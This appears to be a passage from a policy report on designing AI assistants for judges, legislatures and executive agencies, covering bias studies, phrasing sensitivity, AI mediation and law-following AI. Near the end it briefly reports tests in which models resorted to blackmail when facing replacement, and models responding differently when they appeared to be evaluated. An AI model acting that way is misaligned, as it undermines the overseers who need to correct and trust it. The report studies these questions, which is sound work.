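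Hu and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on a large scale with 16 models. They built 177,100 versions of the facts from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, changing one detail at a time across 65 characteristics. These included the sex, age and ethnicity of the defendant or victim, and procedural details such as the level of the court or whether the trial was broadcast online. The researchers dropped cases in which the detail could legitimately matter, as a defendant's occupation does in a bribery case. A court that designed a party-swap test would also need to exclude such cases, since a ministry sometimes has legal powers that a company lacks.

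The study measured inconsistency, meaning how often the sentence changed at all, separately from bias, meaning a systematic shift in one direction. All the models had problems with both, and bias was more pronounced for demographic characteristics. Models with more inconsistency tended to show less bias, which is another reason not to use one measure as a proxy for the other. Neither a model's size nor its release date had a significant effect on fairness, so a court can't assume that a newer model will be fairer. But the study dates from July 2025 and covers criminal sentencing in China, so it is weak evidence of how a current model would treat a ministry in a furniture dispute.

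### Experiments with models as judges

Hu and colleagues compared models with themselves, but other researchers have compared them with judges. In *Judge AI*, the war crimes experiment in which precedent influenced GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, Posner and Saran found that the model behaved much like the law students in the original study and unlike the 31 US federal judges.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (February 2026), gave GPT-5 a more ordinary problem that 61 federal judges had already faced. According to a French report, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, two people from the same state have a car accident in another state, and the court must choose which state's law applies. Wyoming courts follow a rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a looser standard and apply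 the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both parties lived. The experiment varied the court, the place of the accident (Kansas or Nebraska) and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic figure.

*AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, reports that GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%, while GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 50%. A 50% score can come from a consistent rule rather than guessing, because a model that always applied the law of the place of the accident would get every Wyoming case right and every South Dakota case wrong.

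The judges' 52% is less damning than it appears. A standard leaves room for judgement, and some of the "errors" may have been deliberate attempts to avoid a bad result. The original experimenters also acknowledged that, because their rule and their standard pointed to different states, judges who seem to dislike standards may only have preferred one state's law.

For a court's profile, the results on sympathy matter more than the 100% score. GPT-5 showed no significant preference for the more sympathetic party, and this time neither did the judges. This is mildly encouraging, but sympathy is not the same as status, and neither experiment varied whether the government was a litigant.

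Results are much worse when the legal question depends on the meaning of a word. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi tested models on five disputes over the interpretation of a text, with each question rephrased 2,000 times. The answers depended considerably on the phrasing, across several models, training methods and ways of extracting an answer.

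In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) broadened the test to 138 insurance disputes, which they put to 15 models in nine wordings. One wording asked whether the policyholder was covered, another asked whether he was not covered, and another offered the same two options in reverse order. Small changes in format could lead to very different conclusions. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 Americans asked about the same disputes, and only for some models and wordings.

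Purushothama and colleagues point out that a litigant who knew an assistant was sensitive to phrasing could word a brief to exploit it. In court, this unreliability can lead to partiality, because even an assistant with no preference between the parties may favour whichever side can afford to test 2,000 phrasings.

These findings are compatible with Posner and Saran's, because choosing between Kansas and Nebraska means applying a doctrine the experimenters had already settled, whereas deciding whether a trampoline counts as "landscaping" means resolving a question the contract left open. Newer models may also be steadier than the ones Purushothama and colleagues used, which were GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights). A court could reduce the problem by asking each question in many wordings and reporting how often the answer changed.

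### Impartial judges disagree about method

Even if models became perfectly stable, a court would still have to decide how its assistant should read legal texts. The lost benefit form, for example, was "due" on 1 March. A textualist judge asks what an ordinary reader would have understood by "due". A purposive judge asks what the deadline is for, and may conclude that it exists to keep records current, not to penalise people for slow post. Another judge looks first for earlier rulings on similar deadlines. All three can be impartial and would pass a party-swap test, yet two of them may reach opposite results.

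AI models already have leanings of this kind, although no court chose them. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2024) asked ChatGPT and Claude whether the Third Amendment to the US Constitution would stop a state governor from moving into someone's house. The amendment bars quartering soldiers in private homes in peacetime without the owner's consent. ChatGPT's answer was no, since a governor is not a soldier, while Claude's was yes, on the ground that the amendment protects homes from government intrusion more generally. Neither answer is plainly wrong, but a judge who used only one of the products would see a single confident reading, with no sign that it depended on a choice of method.

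Coan and Surden then gave the models two real Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on affirmative action. Without instructions about method, both models followed existing precedent, and they reached the same results when told to decide as liberal living constitutionalists (who hold that the Constitution's meaning develops over time). When told to apply originalism, which looks to the text's meaning at the time of adoption, both overruled the precedents. Both models then changed their answers when given standard counterarguments. Coan and Surden call this pattern the "law of conservation of judgment", meaning that AI moves the moral and political choices in a case to another stage, such as the wording of the instructions, rather than removing them.

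The court therefore can't avoid the question by leaving method out of the profile, because the model would then follow whatever default its developer happened to produce. The court has three options.

A court administration could choose one method of interpretation for everyone. That would make the assistant predictable, and Kieffaber (2025) argues that textualists in particular should accept a predictable machine judge if they take their own commitments seriously. But most legal systems leave the choice of method largely to judges, and a court administration that wrote textualism into the profile would settle a long-running dispute by software configuration. This would be worse if the choice looked technical. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the idea that language models make interpretation objective by supplying empirical evidence of what words mean. A judge who asks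 a model for a word's ordinary meaning, as the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom did with "landscaping", has already assumed that ordinary meaning is what counts.

The court could instead let each judge set the method. Human law clerks already draft in the style and approach of the judge who employs them. The danger is that a model that adopts any method on request, and gives way when the user objects, will mostly confirm what the judge already thinks. Judges could also easily switch methods from case to case to get the results they want, which is harder now because they have to write the argument themselves. Requiring judges to record their method in advance, and logging any changes, would limit the abuse.

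Or the assistant could show several readings, with the result under each and where they diverge. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman treat the interface as one of the main influences on how judges use a model's output, and use Newsom's opinions as case studies. But somebody still has to decide which methods of interpretation to show and in what order, and Wills cites research in which the order of the evidence influenced legal professionals, including judges. Judges with many routine files also don't want to read several theories of interpretation in each one.

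When no higher court has settled a question, the best default seems to be for the assistant to show the judge several readings. The judge then chooses one and defends the choice in the judgment. The assistant should randomize the order of the readings in each case. Where binding precedent exists, the assistant should apply it and say so.

Impartiality requires that the choice of interpretive method not depend on who benefits. A court can test this with pairs of cases, one where the plain text favours the ministry and one where it favours the citizen. If the assistant emphasises the text in the first case and the purpose in the second, it has a bias that swapping the parties' names would probably not reveal.

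### What courts' rules cover

Few official rules deal with any of this. They concentrate on who makes the decision and who checks the output.

The US judiciary's administrative office circulated interim guidance in July 2025. It advised judges not to delegate core functions such as deciding cases, recommended that users independently verify AI output, and urged extreme caution with novel legal questions. Individual courts write their own policies. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) find the tools available to judges unsatisfactory and propose a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could test leading models. That environment would suit party-swap tests, and judges could use it to compare different models' readings of a statute.

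English judges have been more open about their own use of AI. In September 2023 Lord Justice Birss, a Court of Appeal judge, attracted international attention by describing how he had used generative AI to help draft a judgment (Avery, 2026). The judiciary of England and Wales published guidance that December and has revised it since. Under the guidance, judges remain personally responsible for everything issued in their name. It lists summarising long texts as a potentially useful task, provided the judge checks the summary for accuracy, and advises against relying on AI for legal analysis. The advice is sensible, but an accurate summary can still favour one side, for example by putting the ministry's case first and giving it twice the space.

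The European Union's AI Act goes further in law by classifying as high-risk the AI systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It excludes purely administrative uses such as anonymising judgments. The Act's recitals state that humans must make the final decisions. Developers of high-risk systems will have to keep logs, make human oversight possible and examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights. These duties do not apply yet. They would cover a bias towards ministries only if it counted as a threat to the right to a fair trial, and the Act prescribes no test for such a bias.

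China has come closest to giving a court model official values. The Supreme People's Court, which sits at the top of the legal system but below the Communist Party (Chesterman 2022), released its own legal language model, Faxin, in 2024. Like Western guidance, the court's 2022 opinions on judicial AI bar AI from deciding cases in place of judges, but they also require developers and courts to build "socialist core values" into the technology. China's rules for public generative AI services require the same values, so this is one set of values for the whole state rather than a separate judicial profile. Such a model could easily pass a party-swap test on ordinary debt cases. The political guidance would matter in cases where the Party has an interest, and an outside tester would have trouble getting enough of those case files to measure its effect.

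## Deliberation: a profile for legislatures

An AI system for a legislature has many principals, all of them members elected to take different sides, so an instruction that helps one may harm another. A judge's assistant, by contrast, works for one person, whose duty is to favour neither side.

Suppose parliament is debating a bill that would settle the lost-post question from the housing-benefit case by counting a form as filed on the day the ministry receives it. An assistant that kept adding the ministry's arguments would not help a member who wants the best possible speech against the bill. But the clerk who drafts the background paper for all members needs to include those arguments, so a single "deliberative" profile would fail either the member or the clerk.

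### Three systems with different principals

| System | Whose instructions count | What users should be able to expect | Who should approve the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chamber's | Every member's, equally | Equally full answers for all members, and no view on how to vote | A cross-party body in which the opposition can block changes |
| A party's or committee's | The party group's, or the whole committee's | From a party's system, help in winning the argument; from a committee's, the same even-handedness as from the chamber's | The party, or the committee's majority and minority together |
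| A single member's | The member's | Loyal drafting and frank advice, including when the party line would hurt her constituents | The member, within limits that apply to everyone |

Committees are a difficult case because they include both majority and minority members. Most committees of the US Congress handle this with separate majority and minority staff, and a committee could likewise have two AI systems, one for each side. That seems more honest than a shared system that in practice follows the chair's instructions.

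Keeping the party's AI system separate from each member's matters most to members who oppose their leadership. Schneier on Security describes two ways legislative offices can use AI. They can encode the policies of party leaders, which cedes power to those leaders, or they can strengthen each member's own ability to write and argue for legislation. If the party's office writes the system prompt for every member's assistant, a member drafting an amendment against the leadership may get a weaker draft without knowing why. She also needs assurance that her draft doesn't reach the leadership's system, which may run on the same vendor's servers.

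Ministers who sit in parliament should get the same service from the chamber's system as any backbencher, though they can also use their ministry's assistant. Opposition parties have no ministries. Britain has given them public money for parliamentary work since 1975, and a similar grant could pay for their AI systems.

### Deliberation as behaviour

An AI system that works for a party or a member is meant to argue for them, so a deliberative profile belongs mainly to the system that serves the whole chamber. The chamber can test whether that system is deliberative by examining what it writes.

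An AI system treats rival positions fairly if each position's supporters would accept its summary of their view, and staff can test this by asking those supporters. It is easier to check whether the minority gets full answers. Staff can send the same question from a majority member's account and an opposition member's account, then compare the arguments and sources in the replies.

Separating facts from value choices takes care. The number of forms the ministry's mail room loses each year is a fact, even if nobody has counted them, but who should bear the loss is a value choice. Many political statements mix the two. "The amendment is too expensive" combines a cost estimate with a judgement about what the benefit is worth. The system should state the estimate, with its uncertainty, and attribute the judgement to whoever makes it.

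The chamber's system should also not steer members towards agreement, for example by ending every briefing with a compromise. A compromise such as a legal presumption that a form arrived five days after posting may be a good idea, but it is a policy proposal, so the system should offer it only on request or as one option among several. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues more generally that conflicts of value should stay visible in deliberation. It adds that users should be able to tell whether a system changed its answer in response to a reason or to appease them. If a member complains that a cost estimate is unfair, the system should revise it only when she supplies new evidence or finds an error, and should record which of these led to the change.

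### The chair and the minority amendment

The housing committee has fifteen members, nine from the governing majority and six from the opposition. Its clerks use the chamber's system to draft the paper that all fifteen receive before they vote on the deadline bill. Amendment 12, from an opposition member, would add the five-day presumption. The chair tells the system to leave out the analysis of the amendment, saying that the paper is too long and the amendment has no chance.

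A chair's request for a shorter version isn't obviously improper. Chairs control agendas, and in the British House of Commons the chair selects which amendments members debate. If the chair wants the shorter version for himself, the system should write it and mention what it leaves out. The committee's paper is different, because the other members will assume it is complete.

When the chair asks for a short paper without the analysis of amendment 12, the system should write it but add a line saying that the analysis was left out and that any member can request it. Without that line, one member would decide what the other fourteen know. Refusing to write the paper would put software in charge of the committee's paperwork. If the chair asks the system to delete the line, it should decline and point out that he can circulate a paper under his own name. The profile therefore has to make the line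 a limit that the chair cannot remove, rather than a default.

The majority is entitled to defeat the amendment, but it has less claim to decide what the minority may learn from a service that belongs to the whole chamber, even if all nine majority members vote to drop such analyses. It may also be the minority after the next election. An AI system's resistance to such a vote may seem odd, since a majority is entitled to run its committee. Where the rules of procedure do give the majority control over the committee's papers, the system should follow those rules and still keep the line about the omission.

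The problem is subtler when the chair asks only for a shorter paper and the cuts fall mostly on opposition amendments. The clerks could not detect this from any single paper. They would have to compare how majority and minority amendments of similar scope were treated over a whole session.

A sensible profile would group amendments that have the same effect and analyse each group once, rather than give every amendment equal space. In 2015 the Italian senator Roberto Calderoli used software to generate some 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform.

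Members' ratings are a poor guide to whether the system is doing this well. Suppose that a paper slanted towards the government scores 0.9 from each of the nine majority members and 0.2 from each of the six others, while a balanced paper scores 0.6 from everyone. The averages are

(9 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.2) / 15 = 0.62 and 0.60,

so a vendor that trained the system on average ratings would train it to write the slanted paper. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) similarly calls for tests of deliberative quality rather than user satisfaction, because people often prefer validation to a fair hearing of the other side.

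### Evidence from AI mediation

The best-known experiment on AI and deliberation tested a system built for the opposite purpose, finding agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In groups of about five, participants privately wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, a second predicted how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings. Participants then ranked the leading drafts, criticised the winner in writing, and ranked a revised set.

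The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one participant also acted as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. These groups chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs and had no round of criticism, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced committee clerk.

Groups also ended up less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, and it rose by about eight percentage points. In a group of five, one person switching sides moves the measure by 40 points, so the average rise equals one net switch in every five discussions. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge, but groups with a human mediator did in the rounds where the mediator's statement won. This suggests that private mediation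 may matter more than AI.

The evidence on whether the machine flattened disagreement is mixed. On average 29% of a group started in the minority, and minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, rising to 0.36 after the round of criticism. But people's views moved towards the majority more often than away from it. In rounds where the group was initially split, the majority grew 29% to 32% of the time and the minority 20% to 26%. Outside raters also found that the machine captured the majority's view better than human mediators did, and saw no difference between the two in whether the statements included the minority's view.

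Critics object to the goal itself. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design overvalues agreement, keeps participation private and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. He also notes that a language model generated the candidate questions, so the AI partly set the agenda. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" can produce. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe points out that Habermas did not argue for structuring deliberation towards consensus.

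These objections carry more weight in a legislature than in a citizens' group. Five strangers who come to agree on the voting age may simply have persuaded one another. But an opposition party that endorses a blended statement gives up part of the alternative it offers voters, and a chamber does not need a common statement because it can settle the matter by voting.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that scaling up the method might produce short, bland statements. They also acknowledge that it assumes participants are sincere, and ask whether people would still deliberate in good faith with real political stakes. Legislators would use the system repeatedly, so they would have good reason to learn how it works. If they noticed that criticism raises the minority's weight, they would presumably write harsher criticism.

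The rule that combines the rankings is also a political choice. An earlier version of the machine was tested with several rules, from averaging everyone's preferences to counting only those of the most dissatisfied participant. In the committee example, that last rule would favour the balanced paper, 0.6 to 0.2, but would let one stubborn member veto any text. Choosing the rule is close to choosing a voting procedure, so members of a chamber should do it openly.

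Tessler and colleagues suggest a more modest use that suits the chamber's system, in which a mediator aims for a statement of the form "the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y". Parties negotiating the wording of a bill could use such a mediator if they all consented first. A profile could allow mediation on those terms and otherwise have the system describe the disagreement.

Ordinary summaries carry a similar risk even when nobody asks for consensus. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 written opinions from Americans. In a follow-up on two questions with 1,000 opinions each, every model's summaries represented people who considered themselves in the minority less well than everyone else. On tariffs, the gap was as large as 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best and worst models differed by less than 0.1 in overall score. Randomly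 chosen groups showed a gap of 0.002 at most, so group size does not explain the minority gap. The scores came from a small trained model and correlated only moderately with human ratings, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual reasoning, and summaries underrepresented those too. Fewer than a tenth of the opinions fell into both groups. For a legislature, this means that protecting the official opposition is not enough, because a summary may also leave out a majority member who supports the bill for an unusual reason.

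### Owning the expertise

The US Congress has twice created expert bodies to avoid depending on the executive for knowledge. If O'Keefe and colleagues are right, it may soon depend on the executive for AI. In the early 1970s President Nixon refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated, and Congress relied largely on the president's budget office for figures. In 1974 it responded by passing a law that created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). The leaders of the two chambers appoint its director for four years and must by law disregard party affiliation. The office estimates what bills would cost and does not recommend how to vote.

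The Congressional Budget Office's independence allowed it to publish estimates that embarrassed whoever was in power. In 1994, under a director appointed by a Democratic Congress, the office found that President Clinton's health plan would increase the deficit in its early years, although the White House had promised savings. In 2017, under a director appointed by Republican leaders, it estimated that the House Republicans' health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026.

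The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did comparable work on science and technology. Congress created it in 1972 and gave it a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. The OTA produced around 750 studies, which usually set out policy options without choosing among them. Some, such as a 1984 paper that doubted President Reagan's plans for missile defence in space, angered powerful people. After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, they cut off the OTA's funding as part of a drive to shrink Congress's budget, and it closed in 1995. The Government Accountability Office later took over some of its work. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989 and partly modelled on the OTA, still exists.

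The OTA's evenly split board protected the content of its studies but not its budget, which a simple majority controlled. The CBO has been harder to close, partly because Congress's budget procedures rely on its estimates. A chamber that wanted its AI system to last could copy both arrangements by having a balanced board approve the profile and barring committees from reporting a bill without the system's analysis of the amendments.

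Protecting the profile from interference might not be enough, because someone could leave it alone and change the question that the AI system has to answer. In 2025 the CBO estimated that Senate Republicans' bill to extend expiring tax cuts would add more than $3 trillion to deficits over ten years. The chair of the Senate Budget Committee used his authority to set a different baseline, which assumed that the tax cuts would continue anyway. Against that baseline the same bill appeared to reduce deficits, and nobody had to interfere with the CBO's staff.

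### What parliaments use now

Parliaments have guidelines and tools, but these mostly concern accuracy, security and human control. In December 2024 the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the worldwide organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines that parliamentary staff had helped to write. IPU (2024) advises parliaments to start with small pilot projects, keep robust human oversight, train their staff and set rules for disclosing AI use in legislative work. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments*, by 22 experts from 16 countries, also addresses ethics, transparency and accountability. In the case of the chair's request, disclosure would at least tell members that a system had drafted the paper, but not what the chair had asked it to omit.

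In April 2026 an Inter-Parliamentary Union committee acknowledged that many parliaments lack the capacity to keep up with AI. A small parliament probably can't train its own model, but several could share a written profile and the tests for it.

The Italian Chamber of Deputies has gone further than most in building its own AI tools. The committee that oversees its documentation services, led by an opposition vice-president of the Chamber, published a report on AI in parliamentary work in February 2024 and invited researchers to propose uses. Taglialatela's *Da Montecitorio* describes the pilots that followed: Norma for complex documents, tools for drafting texts and amendments, and DepuChat, which is meant to make deputies' work more accountable to citizens. All draw on certified data and have human oversight. Certified data should reduce invented facts, but a summary based only on certified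 documents can still give the majority's amendments twice as much space as the opposition's.

It matters who builds the tool. According to Schneier on Security, the French government produced its own AI model to help parliament consider amendments. That account contains no evidence that the model is slanted, but the government has an interest in how parliament sees amendments to its bills, so an opposition party might reasonably want to inspect the model.

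The US Congress has mostly approved commercial products. On 9 March 2026 the chief information officer of the Senate's Sergeant at Arms, who runs the chamber's security and computers, allowed aides to use ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for official work, including with Senate data. The memo, published by 404 Media, lists drafting, summarising, research and talking points among Copilot's uses. These products are for individual offices, so they most resemble the single member's system. Aides presumably get the vendor's defaults unless an office or the Senate's administrators add instructions. They still lack the more advanced tools that McDaniel described.

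WDBO reported that the House had already approved these tools, and that the Senate's memo left out Anthropic's Claude while the company was in dispute with the Trump administration. There may have been an ordinary reason for the omission, such as an unfinished security review. But the majority leader in practice chooses the Sergeant at Arms, so senators in the minority did not have an equal say over which models their staff could use.

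## Deference and legality: profiles for executive agencies

An AI assistant for an executive agency has to take somebody's side, unlike one for a whole legislative chamber. Its duty is usually called lawful deference, where deference means acting on another person's judgement instead of one's own. But officials owe deference to several people and institutions at once, and these can want different things.

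Suppose a legislature appropriates $25 million for a new flood barrier in each of twelve towns and requires the environment department to pay by 30 September. The president campaigned against the programme but later promised one town, a port, that its barrier would go ahead. In August the head of the department orders staff to hold all twelve payments. Three other towns sue, and a court orders the department to pay them. The department's engineers expect the old barrier in a fifth town, on a river, to fail this winter. An official asks the AI assistant that prepares the payments which ones to send this week, and the answer depends on whom the assistant defers to.

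- Deference to the elected leader's policy releases one payment, to the port.
- Deference to a superior's order releases none.
- Deference to the statute releases all twelve.
- Deference to the court releases three. The court's reasoning may well cover the other nine towns, but its order does not.
- Deference to expert judgement puts the river town first. The engineers know which barrier is weakest, which doesn't make them experts on whether the state should pay for it.

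Several writers have proposed or predicted designs that would settle such conflicts differently. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, describes a model he calls TrumpGPT that carries the president's preferences into every agency. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects a single system that advises the president. Law-following AI would put legality above any principal's wishes. The table adds a profile that one department might write around its own staff's expertise. None of these writers discusses a case like the flood barriers, so the rankings are inferences from their designs.

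| Design | What it would rank first, and what next | This week's payments |
|---|---|---|
| TrumpGPT | The president's policy; the superior's order; statutes and court orders as the president's lawyers read them; experts | The port, plus the three towns that sued if the president's policy is to obey courts |
| DiNapoli's Presidential Model | No ranking inside the department, because it advises only the president | Whatever officials decide, unless the president takes its advice and gives a new order |
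| Law-following AI | Court orders and statutes; then the president and the superior; then experts | All twelve stay due, and the assistant refuses to prepare the hold |
| The department's own profile | Court orders and statutes; then experts on questions of fact; then the president and the superior | All twelve stay due, with the river town first |

### One set of preferences in every agency

Rozenshtein presents TrumpGPT as a warning. Its developers would train it on speeches, executive orders and social media posts, and keep updating it. Agencies would use it to check whether memos, agendas and recommendations matched what the president probably wanted. It would also produce presidential opinions on subjects the president had never considered. For instance, it would derive a position on a wetlands permit rule from energy policy. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most diligent presidents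 can attend to only 20 or 30 major issues. To keep the model accurate, staff would periodically show the president a few of its decisions and correct it.

He thinks existing technology could do this. As an example, he cites the Department of Government Efficiency, which in early 2025 used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. It then used AI to assess whether the work they described was critical to their agency's mission. Sorting emails is much easier than predicting a president's view on wetlands, so the example is better evidence that the government is willing to use AI this way than that the technology is capable of it.

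There is a serious democratic case for such a system. Voters choose a president but not the culture of an environment department. If officials can quietly decline to carry out a policy, an election changes less than voters think. President Truman predicted that his successor, Eisenhower, would give orders from the Oval Office and that "nothing will happen." The Supreme Court's majority relied on the same concern about accountability in *Trump v. Slaughter*, reasoning that voters need to know whom to blame and whom to dismiss when officials use power badly.

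Insulating officials from the president doesn't free them from politics. The majority argued that it tends to give Congress more control over them. In his concurrence, Justice Gorsuch described William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 precedent that the Court overruled. Humphrey seems to have owed his seat on the Federal Trade Commission mainly to party loyalty, and he had close connections with timber interests that the commission had investigated.

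The argument is arguably stronger for AI than for people. If the president doesn't choose the leanings of an agency's assistant, the vendor or the career staff will. A profile written by the staff would build their current habits into the software, and a president elected on a promise to change the agency would have to change the software too. Uniformity would also benefit citizens, because two people with the same case would get the same answer from different offices.

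### What friction protects

Opponents can accept all of this for lawful policies. But voters also elected the legislature that appropriated the money for the flood barriers, and electing a president who dislikes a statute does not repeal it.

Rozenshtein asks whether the friction that presidents complain about, such as slack, professional independence and expert dissent, is what protects citizens from tyranny. Legislatures also rely on some of this friction. He imagines a system that identifies every visa overstay and automatically generates an enforcement action for each one. Lawmakers set harsh penalties expecting officials to save them for serious cases, so an agency that enforced the statute to the letter in every case would produce a severity that no legislature chose.

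A system like TrumpGPT might also give the president less control than it appears to. Suppose it decides a million matters a year and matches what the president would have wanted 95% of the time. That leaves 50,000 mismatches. A president who reviewed five randomly chosen decisions a week would see 260 in a year, including about 13 mismatches. On subjects she has never thought about, she has no preference for the model to match, so she would form one while reading its summary. Officials often misjudge a president's wishes too, but their mistakes differ from office to office, while the model would make the same mistake everywhere.

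Still, friction is a crude safeguard, because staff who can delay an unlawful order can also delay a lawful one, and a president's supporters have good reason to resent that. Britain has a more orderly arrangement, in which a ministry's top official who considers a spending proposal improper or poor value can ask the minister for a written direction. If the minister gives one, the official carries out the proposal, the minister takes responsibility, and the national auditor receives a copy of the direction.

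An agency's assistant could work in much the same way for lawful orders. It would state its objection once, name the person who can overrule it, record the answer and comply. This keeps the elected leader in charge and leaves evidence for others. But whoever controls the system prompt could delete that behaviour in a minute, and a president has no comparable way to change the habits of nearly three million federal employees.

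### One model for the president

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the larger shift in power will come from sending information up to the president. His Presidential Model has a central interface for the president and specialised AI agents, each working from its own classified or unclassified data. There could be one agent for each Cabinet department, or one for each function, such as briefing, legal analysis and red teaming (attacking a plan to find its weaknesses). Keeping the agents' data separate would help stop one agent's invented facts from reaching the others, and would let auditors see which agent did what.

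Before confirming the hold in the flood-barrier case, the president could ask whether it was legal and how the towns would respond. The department's assistant could keep its existing profile. So DiNapoli's design is compatible with separate profiles, while TrumpGPT replaces them.

Few laws would constrain the Presidential Model. DiNapoli notes that most restrictions on the US government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which don't legally bind the president. He finds exceptions, including the Fourth Amendment's limits on surveillance and the Presidential Records Act, and adds that Congress could refuse to fund the model unless it kept logs. It is unsettled whether a president who simply accepted the model's advice would be giving away decisions that the Constitution assigns to her personally. DiNapoli also worries that a sycophantic model could create an echo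 chamber at the top of government.

If a government built both systems, the president would be even more likely to hear her own views repeated back to her. If TrumpGPT had already adjusted every department's reports to suit her known views, her adviser would be drawing on her own opinions. A president who wants good advice needs agencies whose systems report unwelcome facts, so she has a selfish reason to let their profiles differ.

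### Law-following AI and its critics

Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors made the case for law-following AI in 2025, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) summarises and criticises it. O'Keefe and his co-authors start from the law of agency, under which a person who works for someone else keeps an independent duty to obey the law, and argue that an AI agent should have the same duty. The opposite is what they call an "AI henchman", which serves its principal whether or not the act is legal, and which the market might well favour.

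Under this proposal, an AI agent would be a legal actor without legal personhood, so it would have duties but no corresponding rights. Systems for high-risk uses, particularly in government, would need certification before deployment, because later penalties would often be inadequate. Violations may be hard to detect, and immunities can block lawsuits. O'Keefe and his co-authors prefer aligning AI with law rather than values, partly because law comes from a political process, while AI developers don't represent society. This approach is attractive for an agency because it limits deference without relying on the politics of the agency's staff.

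Hernandez Delgado considers the legal status the most workable part. Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts are not legal persons, yet each can hold segregated assets and face lawsuits, and a regulator must approve each one before it operates. The comparison fits a ministry less well because a fund's regulator is outside the fund, whereas another part of the same government would have to certify a government's AI system. The certificate would reassure few people if the president controlled the office that issued it.

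It is also unclear whether the target should be the letter of the law or its spirit. Hernandez Delgado argues that a system trained on the letter of the law may look for the nearest permitted way round it. For example, the department's assistant might pay all twelve towns on 30 September, but into accounts they cannot draw on until the following year. A system that follows the law's spirit has to judge what the legislature was trying to achieve, which brings back the disagreements about values that the proposal tries to avoid.

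Intent raises a related problem. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that legal concepts built around human intentions do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems. Whether a late payment is legal can depend on the reason for it. American budget law, for example, tolerates a delay while staff check the towns' paperwork, but not a delay meant to end the programme. The assistant may see only the instruction to wait and not the reason for it.

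Hernandez Delgado mainly objects that no known method makes a model reliably follow the law or any other value. She cites Anthropic's 2025 tests of 16 models in simulated companies. Every major model did something harmful, such as blackmail, in at least some of the scenarios that threatened it with replacement or set its goal against its operator's. Explicit prohibitions reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. In another study she cites, five of 25 models responded differently to harmful requests depending on whether they appeared to be under evaluation.

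The scenarios were artificial and vendors have since replaced most of these models, so the results do not show how a current assistant would treat a payment order. But they are a good reason not to rely on a single certification test. Hernandez Delgado recommends repeating the tests after every material update and monitoring the system in use.

Another approach is to check legality outside the model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent registry of AI agents, with machine-readable legal instruments that software evaluates each time an agent acts. This method would suit a rule such as "no hold on this appropriation without notice to the legislature", since software can check whether a notice exists, but it would not suit a requirement to act reasonably. The paper lists empirical validation among its open questions.

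Even a perfectly law-abiding assistant would do little for the twelve towns if all it could do was refuse, because the department breaks the law here by doing nothing, and a minister doesn't need an AI system's help for that. The assistant's refusal matters only if payments go out on schedule by default, so that somebody has to act to stop them. Whether they do depends on the design of the payment system, and even the best-written profile cannot make up for a bad design.

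### Whose reading of the law

Suppose the president's attorney general now issues an opinion that the phrase "shall pay by 30 September" allows the department to withhold money for policy reasons. If the assistant treats that opinion as the law, it will pay the three towns with a court order and withhold money from the other nine. The law-following design would then do almost exactly what the president wanted, with no change to its instructions.

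American officials are in a similar position. President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, on 18 February 2025. Section 7 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties." No employee may advance a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States unless one of them authorises it. The section covers regulations, guidance and arguments in court.

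The order binds employees, not AI systems, but the officials who configure and use an AI system are employees, so in practice it would get the same rule. The order bans officials from advancing contrary positions on behalf of the United States, and on that wording an assistant could still warn its user privately that a court might disagree. Agencies may also work out the law for themselves when neither the president nor the attorney general has given an opinion, which must be true of most questions officials face each day.

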